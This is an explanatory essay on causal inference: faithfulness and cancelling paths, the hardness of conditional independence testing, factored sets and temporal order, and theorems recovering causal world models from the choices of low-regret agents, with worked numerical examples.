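Natural latents and the telephone theorem concern the information that variables share, not which variables cause which. A causal graph is a Bayesian network that also predicts the effects of interventions. To predict the effect of forcing a variable to a new value, one deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers can try to infer such a graph from the independences in observed data, or from the choices of an agent that performs well in the environment. Small errors can ruin inference from independences. Inference from an agent's choices has error bounds, but it needs much stronger assumptions.

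### Faithfulness and cancelling paths

The d-separation rule derives independences from a graph. Reasoning from independences back to a graph requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma called this assumption stability.

Under faithfulness, the exact independences determine which pairs of variables are directly linked, and where two variables without a direct link both have arrows into a third. Graphs that agree on both form an equivalence class, and observed data can't distinguish between them. For example, A → B → C and A ← B ← C belong to the same class, but A → B ← C does not.

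Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, use a three-variable model to show how faithfulness can fail. Suppose each unit of exercise directly lowers weight by 0.29 units but raises appetite by 0.5 units, and each unit of appetite raises weight by 0.6. Each variable has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The two paths nearly cancel, so the total effect of exercise on weight is −0.29 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.01. The correlation between exercise and weight is 0.0086, or about 0.00005 bits of mutual information. A study would need about 107,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard 5% test.

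With a smaller sample, a program that tests for independences will probably treat exercise and weight as independent and remove the link between them. Because this test does not condition on appetite, the program will also make both remaining arrows point at appetite: exercise → appetite ← weight. In this graph appetite has no effect on weight, so an appetite suppressant would not lower weight. In reality, each unit of appetite it removed would lower weight by 0.6 units.

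The wrong graph describes the data almost perfectly, so the mistake matters only when someone intervenes. The graph's factorisation error is the mutual information between exercise and weight, 0.00005 bits, and every independence it implies holds to within that amount.

### No sample size is always enough

If faithfulness holds exactly, standard programs eventually find the right equivalence class as the sample grows. But James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved in 2003 that no procedure is uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small chance of error for every faithful distribution. Uhler and colleagues explain that a faithful distribution can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. If the total effect of exercise were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the study would need a hundred times as many people to detect it.

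The problem disappears in this example if the order of the variables is known. Each possible arrow then needs only one test of whether its own effect is zero, and a cancellation between paths can't hide that effect.

When the order is unknown, one remedy is to assume strong faithfulness. For Gaussian variables, this means that every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero exceeds some threshold λ in absolute value. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang, 2012) shows that this kind of assumption restores uniform consistency for linear models, in some cases after modifying the programs.

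Plain faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellation has probability zero if effect sizes come from a smooth distribution, because the exceptions form surfaces with no volume in the space of possible effects. Strong faithfulness also excludes everything near those surfaces. To measure how much that is, Uhler and colleagues took each direct effect to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For ten variables, their formulas and simulations give the following shares of effect sizes that violate strong faithfulness.

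| Threshold λ | Tree | Single loop | Eight parallel two-step paths | Random sparse graphs (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 61% | at least 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | at least 9% | at least 37% | nearly 100% | about 90% |
| 0.001 | at least 0.9% | at least 4.5% | at least 64% | about 70% |

In the random sparse graphs, each variable is linked to only two others on average. A correlation of 0.001 is about as large as the random error in an estimate from a million samples, so even with that many samples, most of these graphs have some nonzero correlation too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

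Keeping the direct effects away from zero greatly reduces the number of violations in trees, where only one path connects any two variables. It makes hardly any difference when there are many parallel paths, even if every effect is at least 0.75 in size, because large effects can cancel as easily as small ones.

*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) relies on a weaker assumption than strong faithfulness, so its procedure sometimes returns "undecidable" instead of an arrow.

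### Why conditional independence is hard to test

Cancellation is a problem even with reliable tests of each independence. But Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no reliable test exists if the conditioning variable Z is continuous and nothing else is known about the distribution. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given Z, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

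A simple construction shows why, at least when X has finitely many values. Start with any distribution in which X and Y depend on each other given Z:

1. Divide the range of Z into intervals so narrow that the sample almost never contains two values from the same one.
2. For each interval, draw a value of X in advance from its distribution given Z, and use that value whenever Z lands there. Draw Y as before, given X and Z.
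3. Z now determines X, so X and Y are exactly independent given Z. But the sample visits each interval at most once, so, averaged over the advance draws, the data look just as they did under the original distribution.

The test must report dependence at most 5% of the time for each set of advance draws, and therefore also for the original distribution.

A similar construction hides dependence. Suppose X and Y start as independent fair coins, unrelated to Z. We then decide in advance, at random for each interval of Z, whether Y copies X or reverses it. X and Y now have one bit of mutual information given Z, but the sample still looks like independent coins. Without further assumptions, therefore, no amount of data can establish that a conditional independence holds to within 0.01 bits.

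Independence is easier to test than conditional independence. To test whether X and Y are independent, one can shuffle the Y values and check whether the original pairing looks unusual. If Z has only two values, one can test conditional independence given Z by shuffling separately within each value. This fails when Z has so many values that they rarely repeat. If Z is a list of 100 fair coin flips, even a million samples will almost certainly contain no repeated value, so there is nothing to shuffle, and the same construction works.

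Shah and Peters therefore propose a test that relies on a smoothness assumption. It predicts X and Y separately from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. In large samples it is valid if the product of the mean squared errors in estimating the average of X given Z and the average of Y given Z shrinks faster than one over the sample size. Fairly smooth relationships satisfy this condition. The test misses any dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

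### Factored sets and the direction of time

Scott Garrabrant introduced a different way to infer temporal order in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). A finite factored set describes each possible outcome as a combination of values, one for each of several factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's.

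Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, develop this into an alternative to causal graphs that also handles variables defined as exact functions of others. Their main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent if and only if they are statistically independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

The noisy bit pair shows how this can reveal order if the first coin is slightly biased. Let X land heads with probability 0.51, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.01. Z records whether the copy is wrong, which does not depend on X, so X and Z are independent. If this independence is structural, X's history doesn't overlap with Z's. Y and Z together determine X, so X's history lies within their combined histories. It must therefore lie within Y's history, which means X comes before Y.

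The theorem concerns exact independence, but one direction extends easily to small errors. If a distribution is within ε bits of one that makes the factors independent, then structurally independent variables have at most ε bits of mutual information. The proof is the same three-step one used for directed graphs.

When we infer order from data, a small error can reverse the answer. In the example, Y and Z share only 0.000011 bits of information. If we make them exactly independent, keeping their separate probabilities and letting them determine X, the new distribution is within 0.000011 bits of the old one. But by the same argument, we would now conclude that Y comes before X. As the coin gets closer to fair, the distance between the two distributions tends to zero, but we still infer opposite orders from them.

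If the coin is exactly fair, all three pairs are independent. These independences can't all be structural, because X's history would then have to lie within Y's without overlapping it. So this method also needs a form of faithfulness, and to tolerate error it would need a strong form that rules out weak dependences.

### Agents that adapt to interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, infer causal structure from an agent's choices. The agent may observe some of the environment's variables, then makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may first intervene by fixing, shifting or flipping a variable, or by choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows which intervention took place. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

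They prove that if an agent's decisions are optimal after all such interventions, then in almost all environments those decisions determine the causal graph over the variables that influence the utility, along with all its probabilities. The observer has to know the utility function and the list of variables. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

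The method finds the point where the agent changes its answer. Suppose an agent wins 1 point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet. When someone turns on the sprinkler, the lawn is wet with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The observer tells the agent that someone has turned on the sprinkler with probability r and has otherwise dried the lawn by hand. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8r, so an optimal agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at r = 0.625. From this the observer can calculate the unknown probability, 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the sprinkler off shows whether the sprinkler affects the lawn.

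An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between r = 0.594 and r = 0.656, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, Richens and Everitt show that the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with the regret when it is small. The recovered graph includes an arrow only if its effect is larger than the possible error, so it may omit weak arrows but contains no false ones. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions whose regret is proportional to those errors.

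Cancelling paths are not a problem here, because the proof uses interventions on all the other variables to find the arrows into a given one. In the exercise example, the corresponding intervention fixes appetite, which leaves only the direct effect of −0.29 on weight.

But the constant in the linear bound depends on the environment. Suppose the observer also wants to estimate how often the sprinkler runs when nobody touches it. If the sprinkler raises the chance of a wet lawn from 0.3 to 0.8, an error in the chance of a wet lawn becomes twice as large in that estimate. If it raises the chance by only 0.01, the factor is 100. For a cause ten links upstream, where each link halves any change in probability, the factor is about a thousand. The proof divides by differences like these without setting a lower limit on them. The words "almost all environments" exclude only those where a difference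 is exactly zero, much as faithfulness excludes only exact cancellation.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability P to within

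√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose pressing a button opens a gate with probability 0.3. The agent has to press it 100 times, and its first action commits it to the goal of the gate opening either at most r times or more than r times. An optimal agent picks the more likely goal, so as r increases, its choice switches near r = 30, which reveals the probability to within about 0.01.

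An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. Raising r by one changes the chance of success by an amount of order 1/√n, so a small regret δ can move the switch by about δ√n presses. As a fraction of the n presses, this is an error of about δ/√n. Together with the rounding error of about 1/n, it gives the bound's behaviour for small δ and large n. For the gate, the general formula gives these limits on the error:

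| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0092 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very deep goals must encode an accurate model. But an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode one. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is best.

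The formula does not explicitly depend on the number of states, but it is weak for rare events. If P is 0.0001, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, the error can be 0.0015, or 15 times P. The error falls below P only when n exceeds about 22,000. If an action can lead to ten thousand equally likely states, each outcome is this rare, so the depth required for a useful model still grows with the size of the environment.

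In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly like 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. In practice, it may therefore be enough for an agent to be competent on average across goals.

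The recovered model contains less causal information than the 2024 model. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

### Objections and what the assumptions cost

Both theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. They are still stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller must model its environment. Both papers point out that the policy in that theorem can be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state.

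*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no agent can realistically be competent at all goals when the world is much larger than the agent. It proves a local version, in which good performance on a small, checkable set of goals certifies only some of the transitions. The 2025 proof also needs only n goals, far fewer than its theorem mentions.

Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of the environment and agents that act partly at random. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 result to decisions that affect the environment.

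Inference from behaviour tolerates error better than inference from independences because it measures each probability on a continuous scale. A small regret moves the agent's switching point slightly, whereas a small error in an independence test can remove one arrow from the causal graph and reverse another. Interventions also separate causes whose effects cancel in passive data.

But the premise covers a huge range of situations and is hard to check. Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, and knowing how well that policy would do usually requires a model of the environment. The agent's success rate alone isn't enough to determine its regret, because even an optimal agent succeeds only about half the time at the switching point in the gate example.

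The agent must also have learned its causal knowledge from somewhere. Richens and Everitt describe a program that learns to predict labels from features. If its training data fit both "labels cause features" and "features cause labels", no learning method can guarantee low regret after every intervention. An agent trained only on records of exercise, appetite and weight has the same problem. If it settles on the wrong graph, it will give bad advice about appetite suppressants, and its regret will be too high for the theorem to apply.
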